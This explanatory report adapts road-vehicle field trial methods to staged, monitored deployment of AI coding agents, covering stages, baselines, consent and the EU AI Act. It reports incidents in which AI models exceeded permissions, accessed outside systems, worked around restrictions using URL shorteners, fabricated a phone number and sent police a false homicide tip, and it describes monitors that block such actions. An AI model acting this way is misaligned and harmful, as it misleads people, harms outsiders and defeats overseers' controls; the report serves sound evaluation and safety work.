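# Staged field trials for measuring how AI agents behave in real use

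## What a field operational test is and why it bears on AI agents

A field operational test (FOT) is a study in which ordinary people use a new system in their daily lives for weeks or months while instruments record what happens. Researchers compare the record with a baseline, measured the same way without the system. The method comes from road transport. Engineers can check on a test track that a collision warning sounds in time, but they have to observe everyday driving to learn whether it makes commuters drive more safely.

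The *FESTA Handbook* (FOT-Net, CARTRE and ARCADE, 2021), a manual that successive European projects kept up to date, gives the usual definition of a field operational test (FOT). It defines an FOT as a study that evaluates one or more functions "under normal operating conditions", in the traffic that participants typically meet, with a design that can identify real-world effects. A function is something a system does, such as warning the driver of a car ahead. The research team has to control when participants have the function so that it can compare results with and without it.

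"Normal operating conditions" means that participants drive as part of their daily routine while the logging equipment runs on its own. They get no special instructions about how or where to drive, and an experimenter rides along only on specific occasions. Each study lasts at least several weeks, and most have run for between a few months and two years, with perhaps a hundred participants.

These rules keep the measurement from changing the behaviour, since a driver with an observer in the passenger seat may well drive more carefully than usual. The length of the trial matters because people adapt. Someone who has learned to trust a warning may start driving right up to the point where it sounds, and a one-day trial would miss that.

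### From driver support to automated vehicles

Field operational tests became popular in the car industry in the early 2000s, when manufacturers and governments wanted proof that driver support systems brought benefits on real roads. In one US project led by General Motors, ordinary drivers from southeastern Michigan used a fleet of 11 Buick LeSabres over 12 months. The cars had forward collision warning and adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the vehicle ahead. NHTSA, the US road safety agency, published the University of Michigan's report on the project. Japan ran a series of large-scale tests from October 2017 to December 2018 and moved parts of some of them onto test courses for safety, according to *Outline of Large-scale Field Operational Test* from SIP-adus, the country's national programme on automated driving.

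Europe contributed mainly by writing the method down. The FESTA project (a loose acronym for Field Operational Test Support Action) ran for eight months in 2007 and 2008 to prepare the first large European tests. Its consortium, which included BMW, Daimler, Volvo, Bosch and several universities, issued version 2 of the handbook in August 2008 (FESTA, 2008). Much of the experience came from outside Europe. Version 4, FOT-Net's *FESTA Handbook* (2011), thanks specialists from Michigan, Virginia and Monash University in Australia.

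In euroFOT, one of the tests that followed, manufacturers gave instrumented cars to drivers in Sweden, France, Italy and Germany. The U.S. Department of Transportation (2014) reported in a summary of the results that about 70% of the drivers felt that forward collision warning increased safety. That figure measures the drivers' opinions, and determining whether the warning did increase safety requires the driving data and a baseline.

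The last version of the FESTA handbook, version 8, dates from September 2021. *The FESTA Methodology*, a page on Connected Automated Driving's European knowledge base, states that nobody will maintain the handbook any longer and that projects on automated vehicles will now use the European Common Evaluation Methodology (EU-CEM). Innamaa, Aittoniemi and colleagues (2025) published the first full version of the *European Common Evaluation Methodology Handbook for Connected, Cooperative and Automated Mobility* in May 2025 and expect to update it in 2028. It is mainly for vehicles at automation level 3 and above, where the car drives itself under set conditions. It covers 18 areas of evaluation, from the technical functioning of a single vehicle to land use and social equity.

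The FESTA handbook was written for systems that ordinary drivers could use every day over long periods. Many automated vehicles were not ready for that, so Innamaa and colleagues designed a methodology that works at any stage of technical readiness, including stages at which a field operational test is impossible. AI agents are mostly ready for everyday use, and companies already give them to ordinary employees for everyday work. The older handbook is therefore the closer model, even if it has been retired. Parts of it also remain in use for road trials. FESTA's *Checklist for setting up and conducting a Field Operational Test* (2025) is a separate reissue of its planning annex, with a note that projects on automated vehicles may find it useful.

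### The FESTA V

FOT-Net, CARTRE and ARCADE draw the work as a letter V. Planning runs down the left arm from broad aims to fine detail, and analysis climbs the right arm back to broad conclusions. With a forward collision warning as the example, the steps are roughly these:

1. **Function.** The team chooses what to test and writes down what it does, where it should work and where it should not.
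2. **Use cases.** They describe the occasions on which the function and a driver interact, such as following another car, and combine each with a situation, such as a motorway in rain and darkness.
3. **Hypotheses.** They turn a general question (does the warning make driving safer?) into a statement that data can contradict, for instance that the warning will increase the minimum time to collision, meaning the seconds left before two vehicles would touch if neither changed speed.
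4. **Performance indicators.** They choose the quantities that will test each hypothesis and give each one a denominator, so that a count of near-crashes becomes near-crashes per 1,000 kilometres.
5. **Study design.** They settle who takes part, for how long, and what the baseline will be.
6. **Data.** They install sensors and loggers, rehearse the whole chain on a small scale, and then collect and store the recordings.
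7. **Analysis.** They check the quality of the data, calculate the indicators and test the hypotheses against the baseline.
8. **Impact assessment.** They scale the results up from the participants to a region or country and weigh the benefits against the costs.

Later steps can force a team to revise earlier ones. For example, if no available sensor can measure what a hypothesis needs, the team has to change the hypothesis. The people who will do the last step should also join at the beginning, because what they need to know determines what the loggers must record.

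A team that fixes its hypotheses early risks looking only for what it expects. To counter this, the handbook provides a checklist of six areas in which a system might have effects. These include the direct effect on the driver, how users adapt over time, how other road users come to imitate them, and how people who have the system interact with people who do not. The last of these applies readily to offices, where an agent's work affects colleagues who never chose to use it.

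### What other kinds of study can show

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring rule. Because every system gets the same tasks under the same conditions, a benchmark can show which of two systems does better on them, though not how people will use either system. Others can repeat the comparison at modest cost.

In a naturalistic study, researchers record everyday behaviour without changing anything. In a driving study, for example, they fit cars with unobtrusive recorders and look for whatever precedes a crash, such as distraction. This method suits open questions about why things go wrong, but it gives weak evidence about cause. If drivers who bought a collision warning system have fewer crashes, the system may be responsible, or cautious people may be more likely to buy one. A company that studies the logs of its customers' agents faces the same difficulty. FOT-Net, CARTRE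 and ARCADE place naturalistic studies and FOTs on a continuum of experimental control, and researchers can often use the same recordings for either kind of study.

Software companies have their own field experiment, the A/B test. They give two versions of a product to randomly chosen groups of users and compare a number such as clicks, purchases or completed tasks. With enough users, the test can detect very small effects, and because the groups are random, the company can attribute the difference to the version. Most A/B tests rely on what the product already logs over a fairly short period, so they can miss harm that appears elsewhere or later, as when an agent deletes a file and a colleague notices three weeks afterward. A company can add outside measures, interviews and several months of observation to an A/B test, which makes it very similar to an FOT.

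Demonstration pilots are more modest and show only that a system can operate in a real place. In early pilots of automated vehicles, participants often ride for only a short time, possibly with a safety driver on board to take over. They can report a first impression, but not how far they would trust the vehicle after six months or what they would do with it when nobody was watching.

### Why benchmark scores leave an agent's behaviour uncertain

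An AI agent is an AI system that uses software tools to work on a task over many steps. A coding agent, for example, reads and edits files, runs commands and tests the result. Researchers mostly measure agents with benchmarks, which leave out much of what shapes an agent's behaviour in real use.

Safety benchmarks for AI agents usually do not test them on live systems. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, a survey from May 2026, covers 40 of these benchmarks. It classes 34 as sandboxed, which means that the agent works in an isolated copy where it can break nothing real, and 26 as giving the agent only a constrained set of tools. It also finds that different benchmarks rank the same models in contradictory orders.

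Part of the trouble with benchmarks is measurement error. A model reaches its tools through a scaffold, the software that passes it information and carries out its commands. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) reports that the same model can look competent with one scaffold and incapable with another. The paper's audit of 150 recorded failures also found that 16 were successes that the scoring program had rejected. Better scoring can fix errors of that kind, but a benchmark would still lack the people and permissions involved in real use.

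Permissions are a good example, because an agent can finish a task without having the authority to do so. *DelegationBench* (2026) notes that most agent benchmarks measure only whether the agent completes the task. Newer ones do test authority, including a set of 286 tasks based on 44 real cases of agents overstepping. But a benchmark's designers decide what the agent may access, whereas in a company that depends on the permissions an engineer happened to grant.

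Agents in real use also deal with people other than their user. Tests of agent safety often include an attacker who plants malicious instructions, but *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) argues that much of what goes wrong in deployment may involve no attacker. Someone with a legitimate part in the task may ask for a change that only the agent's user should authorise.

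The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap" between tests before release and behaviour in the real world. One medical study it cites found clinically unsafe or ambiguous responses across more than 300,000 real interactions with models that had done well on benchmarks. This evidence is more about answers than actions, but there is little reason to expect the gap to shrink once a model can also take actions such as deleting data. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) adds that agents can score well while breaking rules that would bind them in deployment, such as a security policy or a requirement to ask the user first.

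Benchmarks can also understate what an agent can do. In *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) point out that an agent may fail a benchmark because of a login puzzle or a rate limit that a person could clear in seconds. They propose giving agents a few long, real tasks and studying the logs closely. In their first trial, an agent built a simple iPhone app and published it on Apple's App Store with one avoidable human intervention. The logs showed that it had made up a phone number for Apple's review process, which a pass-or-fail score would not have revealed. The run cost $1,000, and 97.5% of that was spent checking whether the review had finished.

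Such evaluations bring in the real world, but Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that a success under favourable conditions shows what an agent can do and is weak evidence of its reliability on a typical attempt. The evaluations also usually lack a comparison with the same work done without the agent. *Testing Agentic Service Systems* (2026) comes closer to the FESTA approach with a "living lab" in which evaluators declare the claim, a strong comparator and the result that would refute the claim before they begin. But recordings, rule-based programs or other agents may stand in for the people in the scenario, and the findings then depend on how realistic those stand-ins are. A field trial, meaning an FOT-style study of any system, uses the real people and counts what happens across all their tasks. It therefore fits the view in *Position: Behavioral Systems Require Behavioral Tests* (2026)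 that researchers should evaluate the agent together with its environment instead of the model alone.

### From a car function to an agent

The method needs some changes to work for AI agents. A collision warning does one thing, so a test team can list the situations in which it should activate. FOT-Net, CARTRE and ARCADE call for such a list, with situations that do not overlap and together describe the whole use case. Nobody can write that list for an AI agent because its task is open-ended. Users can ask a coding agent for almost anything that software can do. A team can instead specify the agent's operating conditions, which are the tasks, permissions, tools and settings in which it is meant to work, and then record what people actually ask of it. These conditions correspond to an automated vehicle's operational design domain, the roads and conditions in which it can drive itself reliably.

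Agents also change faster. A warning function can stay the same through a year of testing, but an agent's supplier may replace the underlying model or the software around it within weeks. The handbook describes a milder form of this problem with navigation devices and smartphone apps, and advises teams to control updates so that the results stay clear. For an agent, that could mean keeping participants on a version they know is out of date, which is hard to reconcile with normal operating conditions.

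In a hypothetical example, a company with 600 software engineers runs a 12-week trial to find out whether a coding agent is safe to give to all of them. It gives the agent to 300 engineers chosen at random, which is the treatment. The other 300 work without it and form the baseline. Each group completes 10,000 tasks, or about 33 per engineer. These tasks are the exposure, meaning the amount of use during which something could have gone wrong.

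This invented company counts harm in "destructive actions", which means deleting or overwriting data when the task did not call for it. It hypothesizes that destructive actions are more frequent with the agent than without it. Its performance indicator is the number of destructive actions per 1,000 tasks, so ten in a group that did 10,000 tasks would give a rate of 1. The company has to count them with equal care in both groups, because engineers working alone also sometimes delete the wrong data.

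## The stages of a trial and the protection of people affected

The hypothetical company now has something to count, but it should introduce its coding agent in stages, as road trials do, rather than give it to 300 engineers at the start. Each stage exposes more people to the system than the last, and the team may go further only if the evidence from the current stage supports it.

### Acceptance tests, rehearsal and main test

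The FESTA Handbook's *Annex A FOT Implementation Plan (FOTIP)* (2021) sets out the stages of a trial as an ordered checklist, starting with acceptance testing. The team specifies what each piece of equipment must do, then tests it against that specification under all the conditions the team can foresee. This covers the function under test, the data loggers and the support systems, including a "panic button" for switching the function off if it goes wrong. New cars also run for about 1,000 kilometres so that ordinary faults appear before participants drive them.

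The next stage is a pilot, which the checklist calls a "full dress rehearsal". A few participants go through the briefing, the training and the driving, for about as long as participants in the main test will. The team picks routes where critical situations are likely, or stages some on a test track, because a logger that saves data only in such situations might otherwise go untested. The team also checks the instruments against a second, independent set. The analysts run their whole analysis on the pilot data so that they can add any missing signals before the main test.

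The project manager, the researchers, the technical support team and the management team then sign off on the pilot, which allows the main test to begin. The first task of the main test is to confirm that all the earlier signatures exist. This paperwork matters because a team running late may be tempted to shorten the pilot, which the checklist warns against.

Most of the equipment in an agent trial is software: the agent's tools, its permissions, the logger and the control that stops a run. The acceptance tests can be crude. For example, the team can run a script that deletes a dummy database, then check that the log shows the deletion and that an alert reaches a person. They can also try to open an outside website from inside the test environment to check that it is isolated, and press the stop button during a run to check that it works.

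Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four security tests in which the company's Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The test instructions stated that the model was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the model to the open internet. Testers would probably have found the fault if they had tried to reach an outside address before the first run.

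The search for such cases was also incomplete. Anthropic first scanned roughly 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. The scan missed a set of transcripts from runs with internet access, which the company identified only in August 2026 and which contained a fourth incident from January. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as severe. In a pilot, the team can test this kind of detection by hiding known incidents in the records and counting how many the analysts find.

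### Safety drivers and fixed routes

L3Pilot, a European project with 34 partners and a budget of €68 million, ran from 2017 to 2021. It had to apply FESTA's order of steps to prototypes, which could drive themselves on motorways, in cities or while parking but were not yet on the market. *Applying the FESTA methodology to automated driving pilots* (Innamaa, Louw and colleagues, 2020) explains how the project adapted the method.

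FESTA's V goes straight from choosing sensors to collecting data. L3Pilot divided that step into setting up the test site, pre-tests, tests and a wrap-up. The pre-tests ran every phase of the project on a small scale, because the team would have few chances to make corrections once data collection began. In the wrap-up, each site had to report any departures from the plan and any software update that might have changed how the car behaved or what users experienced.

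The larger changes were on the road, where the cars drove only on predetermined routes and specially trained safety drivers were required for safety, legal and ethical reasons. Innamaa and colleagues acknowledge that this ruled out the kind of research that an FOT makes possible. Safety drivers are there to keep the drive safe and cannot represent customers. Some of the other test users worked for the car makers, and such employees may drive more and have more education than the average person. The project therefore added driving simulators, questionnaires and "Wizard of Oz" vehicles, in which a hidden person drives while the participant believes the car is driving itself.

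An AI agent does not need a trained operator, but one with wide permissions can do damage that its user does not foresee. A careful company will therefore want someone to watch the agent for a while and be ready to step in, as a safety driver does in a self-driving car.

### Five stages for an agent

#### Replay

The team takes tasks that engineers have finished, restores the code and data to their earlier state in an isolated copy, and gives each task to the agent. The team can run the same task ten times to see how much the agent's behavior varies, and compare the results with what the engineer did. This gives a first estimate, which a public benchmark cannot provide, of how often the agent attempts a destructive action when doing the kind of work the company does.

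Replay leaves out the user and the outside world. A task in the archive has a tidy description, often one that somebody improved after the work was done, whereas an engineer in a hurry types half a sentence. If the agent contacts a service that the engineer never used, the archive has no reply to return. The agent may also notice that it is in a test and behave differently.

#### Shadow stage

In a shadow stage, the agent works on live tasks, but the actions it proposes are not carried out on the company's systems. Hospitals test medical AI similarly in silent trials, where a model makes predictions about current patients but clinicians cannot see the predictions, so they cannot affect anyone's care.

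*The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes a silent trial of a model that detects obstructed kidneys in infants from ultrasound images. The model had scored 0.90 in development, on a measure where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance, but it scored 0.50 on new patients. The patients' ages, the balance between left and right kidneys, and the hospital's image format had all changed. After the researchers corrected for these changes, the model scored between 0.85 and 0.91 on two further sets of patients. The failure put no child at risk, and a test on archived images alone would probably have missed it.

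The method only partly works for agents. A diagnostic model gives one answer, which researchers can later check, but an agent needs the result of each step before it can choose the next. If none of its actions take effect, the team learns little beyond what the agent would do first.

The team can get around this in two ways. It can let the agent act in a disposable copy of the live system, although the copy has no customers and no colleagues who reply. Or it can follow the engineer's own work and ask the agent at each step what it would do next. This gives an error rate per step, but it doesn't show how the agent would act after its own earlier mistakes. Suppose the agent proposes something destructive in one step out of 1,000. If the steps were independent, about 5% of 50-step runs would contain at least one such proposal (1 − 0.999⁵⁰). Steps in a real run are not independent, because one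 misreading of the task can cause errors in every later step, so the true share could be well above or below 5%.

Engineers should not see the proposals during this stage. If they do, they will start to borrow from them, and the team will no longer know what the engineers would have done alone.

#### Actions that a person approves

At this stage, the agent's actions take effect, but only after an engineer approves each one. The team can see real requests for the first time, and how often engineers accept, edit or refuse the agent's proposals. A refused deletion is a near miss, an event that could have caused harm but did not.

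The team cannot observe how the agent would behave without the approver. Suppose that over 1,000 tasks the engineers in the invented company refuse nine destructive actions and approve one by mistake. The recorded harm is 1 per 1,000 tasks, but the agent proposed 10 destructive actions. Without approval the rate might be closer to 10, but even that is a guess, because some refusals ended runs that would have done further damage, and others gave the agent information that made it more careful for the rest of the task.

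Requiring approval also changes how people use the agent. Somebody who has to confirm fifty steps will probably give the agent smaller tasks and stay at the desk while it works. After a few hundred harmless confirmations, the same person may approve without reading. Mistaken approvals come to light only if somebody looks for them, so a second reviewer has to check a sample of the approved actions. The team could measure attention more directly by planting fake destructive proposals, provided the engineers know in advance that some will be fake.

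Safety drivers distort road data in much the same way. In their handbook, Innamaa and colleagues warn that conflict and intervention counts from cars with safety drivers probably understate the risk in ordinary use, because these drivers are trained to anticipate trouble. By contrast, some coding agents come with step-by-step approval as a normal setting, so results from the approval stage are valid for engineers who use that setting, but only while they keep it switched on.

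#### Action within limited permissions

In this stage the agent acts alone within boundaries. It might be allowed to edit files in its own copy of the code but not to touch the production database that customers depend on. For the invented company, this is the 12-week main test. It gives the first fair estimate of how many destructive actions the agent takes per 1,000 tasks when it acts without a person in between, and of how engineers adapt when they no longer watch each step.

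A trial's estimate of an agent's behavior holds only within the limits set for that trial. An agent without access to the production database cannot delete it, so the team cannot tell from a clean record whether it would. Blocked attempts are more informative. If the agent tries 40 times to open something it has no permission to open, the team learns what it might do with access. The logger should therefore record blocked attempts as carefully as successful actions.

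#### Wide use

Finally, all 600 engineers get the agent, with whatever permissions the company considers normal. Harms too rare to show up in a 12-week trial can now appear. But once everyone has the agent, nobody is left to compare them with. The company can keep a comparison group for some months by giving the agent to the remaining teams in random order.

### Who decides, and on what evidence

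It is best to write the rules for going on before a stage begins, when nobody yet knows whether the results will be convenient. The rules should also be lopsided. A team may stop at any time because of harm, but it should not go on early because the first two weeks looked good, since a short run without incidents is weak evidence about rare ones. For the invented company, the rules might look like this:

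| Stage | Evidence for going on | Reason to step back |
|---|---|---|
| Replay | The logger catches every planted deletion, and the agent attempts about as few destructive actions as the engineers made on the same tasks | A run reaches a live system |
| Shadow | The rate on live tasks is close to the rate in replay | The live rate is clearly higher, so the archive did not represent current work |
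| Approval | Engineers refuse nearly all planted destructive proposals, and the agent makes few real ones | Engineers approve planted proposals without reading them |
| Limited permissions | All 10,000 tasks are complete, and the rate is not meaningfully above the baseline | The company loses data it cannot restore, or someone outside it is harmed |
| Wide use | None, since this is the last stage | The rate rises, or the company changes the model or its permissions |

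A trial can move back to an earlier stage without starting over. If engineers approve planted proposals without reading them, the agent may be fine, and the company can return to the shadow stage while it redesigns the approval screen. But a new model should go through replay again, which takes little work once the archive exists.

The table doesn't specify who applies the rules. In the invented company, the people reading the results are likely to be the managers who want the agent. The FESTA Handbook asks that the evaluation be independent and that others recognise it as independent, but people inside the project still give the sign-offs. California goes further with driverless cars: its Department of Motor Vehicles issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one and deployment to the public, so a company cannot move to the next stage without the department's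 approval.

The same department can also return a company to an earlier stage. In October 2023, after a car operated by Cruise struck a pedestrian in San Francisco and dragged her along the road, the department suspended Cruise's permits for deployment and driverless testing but left its permit for testing with a safety driver in place. One stated reason was that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Withholding evidence is a good reason to move any trial back a stage, since every later decision depends on the evidence.

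No authority issues such permits for coding agents, but AI companies set some conditions for themselves. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that the company moved teams off their usual work after the security incidents and required each team to meet security criteria before returning. Both Anthropic and OpenAI have also released some models to selected partners first, which resembles a stage of a trial.

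A rule for a whole stage acts too slowly to prevent a single deletion, so a trial also needs a rule that acts within a run. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that monitors for a model trying to escape its test environment or unexpectedly gaining internet access. When it detects either, it blocks the action before it takes effect, ends the task and alerts a person. It works like the panic button in the road trials, except that no participant has to press it. Ending a run early affects the measurement, because the team cannot see what the agent would have done next. The team should count such runs separately and not as safe completions.

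### The gap between the agent tested and the agent in use

Even when a trial passes every gate, the system it tested differs from the one the company will eventually use. Innamaa and colleagues note in their handbook that researchers often test prototypes, while the people who commission the research want to know about mature cars that millions of ordinary drivers own. In Guideline 3.4, they ask the team to describe both systems and list the differences in a table, with the consequence of each.

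In the handbook's example, the test car travels at up to 20 km/h and keeps at least two seconds behind the car ahead. The mature car that the researchers have in mind travels at up to 50 km/h and keeps 1.6 seconds behind. Data from the test car may therefore understate the effects on congestion or safety. The safety driver also changes lanes by hand, so the researchers need another source of data on automated lane changes. For each row, the researchers should decide whether to use the data as they are, adjust them or look elsewhere.

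The gap is of another kind for an agent. The coding agent in the trial is usually a finished product, so the differences lie mostly in the permissions, the supervision and the people. For the invented company, the table could read:

| Aspect | In the 12-week trial | Assumed in later use | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permissions | The agent edits its own copy of the code | It can also change the production database | The trial gives no rate for damage to production data; blocked attempts give a hint |
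| Supervision | Engineers know that researchers read the logs | Nobody reads the logs routinely | Engineers may be more careful in the trial, so the rate is probably too low |
| Users | 300 engineers with a briefing and a help line | 600 engineers, and later staff who cannot program | The rate may carry over to the other engineers but not to non-programmers |
| Tasks | Work that engineers choose to hand over in the first 12 weeks | Larger and riskier work as trust grows | The rate needs recalculating for the new mix of tasks |
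| Stop rule | A classifier blocks suspicious actions | The company may relax it after complaints about false alarms | Results hold only while the classifier stays as it was |
| Version | One fixed model | Whatever the supplier currently offers | Each new model needs at least a fresh replay |
| Other agents | One agent for each engineer | Several agents working on the same files | The trial gives no data on conflicts between agents |

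Most of these gaps make a trial look safer than later use will be. A company that multiplies the rate of problems in its trial by the number of tasks it expects next year will therefore probably underestimate how many problems will occur.

Some tests have the opposite bias. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, in which the model Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. In 9 of 43 runs (about one in five), the model took actions outside the scope of the test that affected real people and organisations. The task called for hacking, the institute had deliberately switched on internet access, and the usual cyber safeguards were off. A gap table for this test would have an entry in almost every row, so the figure is of little use for predicting what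 happens when an engineer asks an agent to fix a bug. It is strong evidence that such a test needs better isolation, and the institute no longer gives these tests internet access as standard.

### People who agreed and people who did not

The institute's test harmed people who had no part in it, and an ordinary field trial can do the same. Researchers usually protect participants through informed consent. The FESTA Handbook requires consent and approval from the relevant ethics and privacy committees before anyone takes part. It also calls for telling participants beforehand what could get them expelled from the study.

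Consent is harder to obtain properly at work. If a fleet manager volunteers the company's drivers, the research team still needs each driver's agreement, and according to the checklist, the ethical requirements may be difficult to meet with employees. Drivers may also worry that the recordings will show their managers when they take breaks. An agent's logs reveal at least as much about an engineer, including which tasks took three attempts. The invented company could promise that no manager will see individual logs and let engineers drop out without giving a reason.

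None of this covers the other people whom an agent can affect, such as a colleague in the baseline group whose files it overwrites, a customer whose records it can read, or someone who runs a website it visits. Road trials also affect drivers who haven't given permission, but those drivers have some protection because the test car must meet roadworthiness rules, its driver must hold a licence, and the project must carry insurance. An AI agent that fills in a form on a stranger's website has no licence, and the website's owner often cannot tell that it is an agent.

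On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 was running an automated test in which it made up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carried them out. One page, on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, had a form for tips. The model wrote that it might have information and claimed to recall "seeing someone matching the description" near the scene. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that the page contained no description of a perpetrator.

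The police knew nothing of this until Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days later. They then found the tip in the site's records, marked as spam and never forwarded to investigators, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The department called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable" and said that unsolved cases involve real victims and grieving families. By this report's definition, the tip was a near miss, because a spam filter or a clerk on the receiving end, rather than Anthropic's safeguards, kept it from wasting an investigator's time.

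The model's instructions told it never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive. Bot Mutiny quotes the company as saying that they "did not rule out form submissions". A list of forbidden actions will always have such gaps, because its writers have to think of everything. A list of permitted actions is safer because it also blocks actions that its writers didn't foresee. If the test had allowed the model only to read pages and to fill in forms on sites that Anthropic had set up, the rules would have excluded a police tip line without anyone having to think of it. The test would have been less realistic, though, since forms on a practice site are not the ones that people use.

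The tip was one of several cases that Anthropic disclosed on 9 October. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorts them into four categories:

- running commands on a server by exploiting a basic software flaw
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website
- getting around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee
- using URL shortening services to evade limits in the model's web tool

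Some of the websites belonged to federal, state and local government agencies in the US. The company judged the real-world impact to be minimal, briefed the White House and notified each agency. It described most of the behaviour as "persistence", in which the model works around a restriction when it cannot complete a task as given. This is a concern for staged trials, because the stage with limited permissions depends on the model staying within its restrictions.

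The disclosure doesn't give the number of incidents, the number of transcripts reviewed or the share of runs affected, as Rijo (2026) points out in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*. Readers therefore can't tell whether such incidents happen in one run in a hundred or one in a million. Most of the cases came from a review of old transcripts that began in July 2026, which helps explain how a message could go unnoticed for so long.

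Anthropic responded by switching off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. Rijo reports that, according to the company, the new tooling blocked every case in the disclosure. Blocking those cases is necessary, but it is a fairly weak test because the company already knew about them. Planting incidents of kinds that the monitor's designers have not seen would be a better test.

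The invented company could therefore limit the agent to approved websites during the trial, make it identify itself in anything it sends, and give outsiders an address for complaints. It could also set deadlines, for instance reviewing every outgoing message within a day and telling anyone affected within three days. Reading the logs only at the end of the 12 weeks would cause a delay almost exactly as long as the one in Philadelphia.

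### Article 60 of the EU AI Act

European law has rules for testing AI on real people, although they reach fewer trials than one might expect. Article 60 of the EU AI Act, the Union's main law on artificial intelligence, covers tests "in real-world conditions" before a system goes on the market. It applies to the high-risk uses that Annex III of the Act lists, such as recruitment, credit scoring, education and law enforcement. A company that wants to run such a test outside an official test programme has to meet conditions that include the following:

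- It submits a testing plan to the national market surveillance authority and obtains approval. Silence for 30 days counts as approval, unless national law rules that out.
- It registers the test and has a legal presence or representative in the Union.
- The test lasts no longer than necessary and at most six months, with one possible extension of six months.
- Participants give informed consent, with a narrow exception for law enforcement. They can withdraw at any time without giving a reason and have their personal data deleted.
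- People with suitable qualifications oversee the test.
- It must be possible to reverse or disregard the system's predictions, recommendations and decisions.

If a serious incident occurs, the company has to report it and either fix the problem at once or suspend or end the test. It is also liable for damage.

Under the Act as adopted in 2024, Article 60 applies from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the main requirements for high-risk systems, which are in a different chapter, and extending Article 60 to AI in certain regulated products. The proposal would change the article's text but not its starting date, so anyone planning a test needs the current consolidated version of the Act.

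The invented trial would most likely fall outside Article 60 in any version. Annex III does not list writing software, and the agent is already on the market. This could change if the company used an AI system to judge its engineers' performance from the trial logs, because Annex III covers monitoring and evaluating workers.

Two of the conditions also fit agents badly. The Act requires consent from "subjects", whom it defines as the people who take part in the test, so it does not require consent from the owner of a website that an agent visits. The reversibility requirement suits a system that recommends loan decisions, which an official can overrule, but an agent cannot take back a message it has sent to the police. Reversing a deletion depends on backups, so the company should try restoring one during the acceptance tests.

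## Baselines: what the agent is compared with

The invented company may leave the stage of limited permissions only if the rate of destructive actions is "not meaningfully above the baseline". To apply that rule, it has to choose a baseline, keep it comparable with the treatment, and work out how small a difference a trial with 600 engineers can detect.

### The same people twice, or two groups

In a within-subjects design, every participant spends part of the trial with the system and part without it. If half start with the system and half without, and then they swap, the trial is a crossover. Drivers, for example, differ greatly in how fast and how carefully they drive, but comparing each driver's behavior with and without the system removes those differences. According to FOT-Net, the design therefore needs fewer participants and is more likely to detect a real effect.

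Its weakness is carry-over, meaning that experience in one period affects behaviour in the next. Someone who has driven with a navigation system for a month may remember the routes after it is gone. The problem is worse with a coding agent, because engineers who lose it after six weeks may have changed how they split up their work, and the code it wrote is still in the files they have to edit. Drug trials often leave a gap between periods so that the first drug can wear off, but a gap won't remove the agent's code from a company's systems. The team can at least check for carry-over by looking at the engineers who went without the agent first, since their baseline was measured before they used it.

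A between-subjects design puts each participant in only one condition. This avoids carry-over between conditions but requires more people, because differences between individuals no longer cancel out. Random assignment keeps those differences from systematically favouring one group. The team can also match participants on characteristics such as age or experience before assigning them. FOT-Net points out that matching on many characteristics requires a large pool of candidates and assumes the researchers know which characteristics matter. The invented company could match engineers on seniority and on how often they work with databases. It probably has no record of who is careless with backups, but random assignment tends to balance that too.

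Two groups in one company still affect each other. An engineer in the baseline group may review code that the agent wrote, or lose a file that a colleague's agent deleted. The company should count that deletion against the agent, even though the loss occurred in the baseline group. Randomising whole teams instead of individuals could reduce these effects, but it would make the estimates less precise, as discussed below.

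### Equal periods and a group that shares the calendar

FOT-Net advises making the baseline and treatment periods equally long, so that the same variations can occur in both. Teams often limit the baseline to a few weeks before what they consider the real trial. For drivers, the obvious variation is the season. To account for it, a team can run the whole trial within one season, run it for more than a year so that both periods cover the same seasons, or keep a control group that doesn't use the system over the same period.

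Baseline and treatment periods of equal length can still differ in ways that affect the results. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) describes a trial at the Chinese online retailer Alibaba with 5,940 new customer-service workers. For the first four weeks, none of them had the company's AI assistant, and for the next four, a randomly chosen 2,895 had it. Only the treatment period, from 23 January to 19 February 2024, included the Lunar New Year. A before-and-after comparison would have mixed the assistant's effect with the holiday's. The other 3,045 workers went through the same holiday without the assistant, so the researchers could separate the two.

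The usual calculation is a difference in differences, which is the change in the treatment group minus the change in the control group. Suppose that, in the invented company, engineers with the agent go from 0.9 destructive actions per 1,000 tasks before the trial to 1.3 during it. Engineers without the agent go from 0.8 to 0.9 because of a rushed product release. Leaving chance aside, the agent accounts for 0.4 − 0.1, or 0.3 per 1,000 tasks. To calculate this, the company has to start logging 12 weeks before it hands out the agent.

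### What a field trial can establish about causes

A field operational test gives up some control for realism. FOT-Net expects "a lot of disturbing factors" compared with more experimental set-ups, and Innamaa and colleagues accept that a team cannot control every condition in the field and has to log some and allow for them in the analysis. Random assignment can still support a causal claim, but only about what the team randomised. If the company randomises access to the agent, it can attribute a difference between the groups to access, at that company during the trial. If it then finds that destructive actions are most common among engineers who gave the agent database work, it cannot conclude that the agent handles databases badly, because database work may simply offer more chances to destroy something.

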